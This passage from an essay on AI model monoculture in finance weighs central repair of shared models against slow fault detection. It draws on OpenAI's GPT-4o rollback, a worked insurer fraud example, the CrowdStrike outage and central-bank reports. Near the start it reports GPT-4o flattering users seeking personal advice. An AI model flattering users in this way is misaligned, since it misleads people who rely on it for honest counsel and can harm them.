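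A slower change in how people used ChatGPT contributed to the sudden fault. OpenAI says that people had started using it for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery can do more harm in such conversations than in requests for computer code. OpenAI's tests had not kept up with the change, and the company responded only after a conspicuous failure. However, this is one company's account of its own mistake, and there is no comparable group of smaller providers to show whether they would have noticed sooner.

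### Repairing everyone at once

The GPT-4o case supports the strong argument that shared systems can be easier to repair. Any user can report the fault, one team can diagnose it, and one update can reach everyone. With forty different systems, somebody may have to repeat this work many times, and the slowest customers may stay exposed for years. Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture mainly on other grounds, by questioning how much harm it does.

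Suppose a new fraud has a 25% chance of fooling any given model. If forty insurers run independent models, the fraud fools about ten of them. Each affected insurer works alone and takes 20 weeks to find and repair the problem. If all forty share one model, the fraud has a 25% chance of fooling everyone, but the provider can combine their reports.

| Arrangement | Insurers fooled | Weeks until repair | Average harm, in insurer-weeks |
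|---|---|---|---|
| Forty separate models | About 10 | 20 | 200 |
| One shared model, fault seen quickly | All 40, or none | 3 | 30 |
| One shared model, fault unseen for a year | All 40, or none | 52 | 520 |

An average of ten insurers are fooled in every row, so the average harm depends only on how long detection and repair take. Sharing reduces the average harm whenever it shortens that total time.

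But an average treats one large disaster the same as many scattered losses. In the last row, the shared model has a three-in-four chance of causing no harm and a one-in-four chance of causing 2,080 insurer-weeks of harm. That matters if forty insurers failing together would do more damage than forty failing at different times. The comparison also assumes that insurers with separate models never share information. If the thirty whose models caught the fraud told the other ten, the repair might take much less than 20 weeks.

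### When central repair fails

A provider can fix a shared system centrally only if someone notices the fault. OpenAI's users could see the flattery and complain about it. But insurers that pay forged claims without investigating them don't notice anything wrong, so a provider could serve forty such insurers for years without receiving a useful warning.

A repair also has to reach users. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed update through a fast central link, causing a worldwide IT outage. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites the outage as a cause of disruption to banking and payment services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand, one at a time. Users noticed the problem immediately, so the case is an example of shared failure but not of slow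 detection.

A provider that causes the fault may also be slow to recognise it, especially if its own measurements look good, as OpenAI's did. And a developer cannot withdraw copies of a model that people have downloaded to run themselves, a limitation Marketing AI Institute raised after the GPT-4o rollback.

The most important limit is that after a shift, an earlier version may be just as wrong as the current one. Restoring it works when the latest change caused the problem, because the earlier version still suits current conditions. Corn breeders were fortunate that the new fungus attacked the newer cytoplasm and that the older kind resisted it. An insurer facing forged photographs would gain nothing by restoring last year's fraud model. The provider would have to find a new response before a fast central link could deliver it.

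### What financial authorities have said

Financial authorities have paid more attention to common failure and herding than to late detection. In its April 2025 report, the Bank of England warned that an unknown error in a widely used model component or data library could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The Bank's main precedent was the 2008 financial crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped fuel a debt bubble. This comes close to slow failure, since a hidden error can build up for a long time before it causes losses. But the 2008 crisis did not depend on today's AI models, so the comparison is only an analogy.

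The Bank of England also warned that AI models may respond particularly poorly to unprecedented shocks, and that similar trading models could lead firms to sell at the same time, as the funds did in 2007. Its evidence on AI itself came largely from surveys and conversations with firms. About half of the firms in one survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. Autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. The Bank's report also describes possible benefits, including better risk management and more customised investments, which could make firms' portfolios less alike.

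The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found "still little empirical evidence" that correlations driven by AI affect market outcomes in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). However, only a limited number of the 28 authorities that answered its survey collected any information about such correlations. Fewer than half gathered data on AI adoption every year, and none did so more often. Data collected this infrequently could easily miss a shift that changed firms' behaviour within weeks.

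The board suggests counting how many institutions use each of the common pretrained models. It also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors relied on ChatGPT when trading, but not that it led them to make the same trades.

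In April 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The committee wanted the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would bring them under special oversight, but the government had not yet designated any. The Bank was also working with authorities abroad on simulations of when AI trading agents would herd. These could provide better evidence than surveys if they included a change in conditions and compared agents built on one model with agents built on several.

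The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks were using generative AI by the autumn. It also covers a speech in which Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned that firms relying on similar models could all react in the same way. She said most uses still involved limited autonomy, although AI agents were beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

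In November, the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), which drew partly on recent surveys. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that reliance on a few providers could expose institutions to shared risks even when they used AI for different tasks.

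Counting the firms that depend on one provider is easier than measuring how similar their decisions are, and the two create different risks. If forty insurers run their models on one provider's computers and those computers stop working, all forty lose service, even if their models are completely different. A register of providers and outages would not show that all forty models had missed a new fraud. A supervisor would need the results of the insurers' spot checks to detect that.
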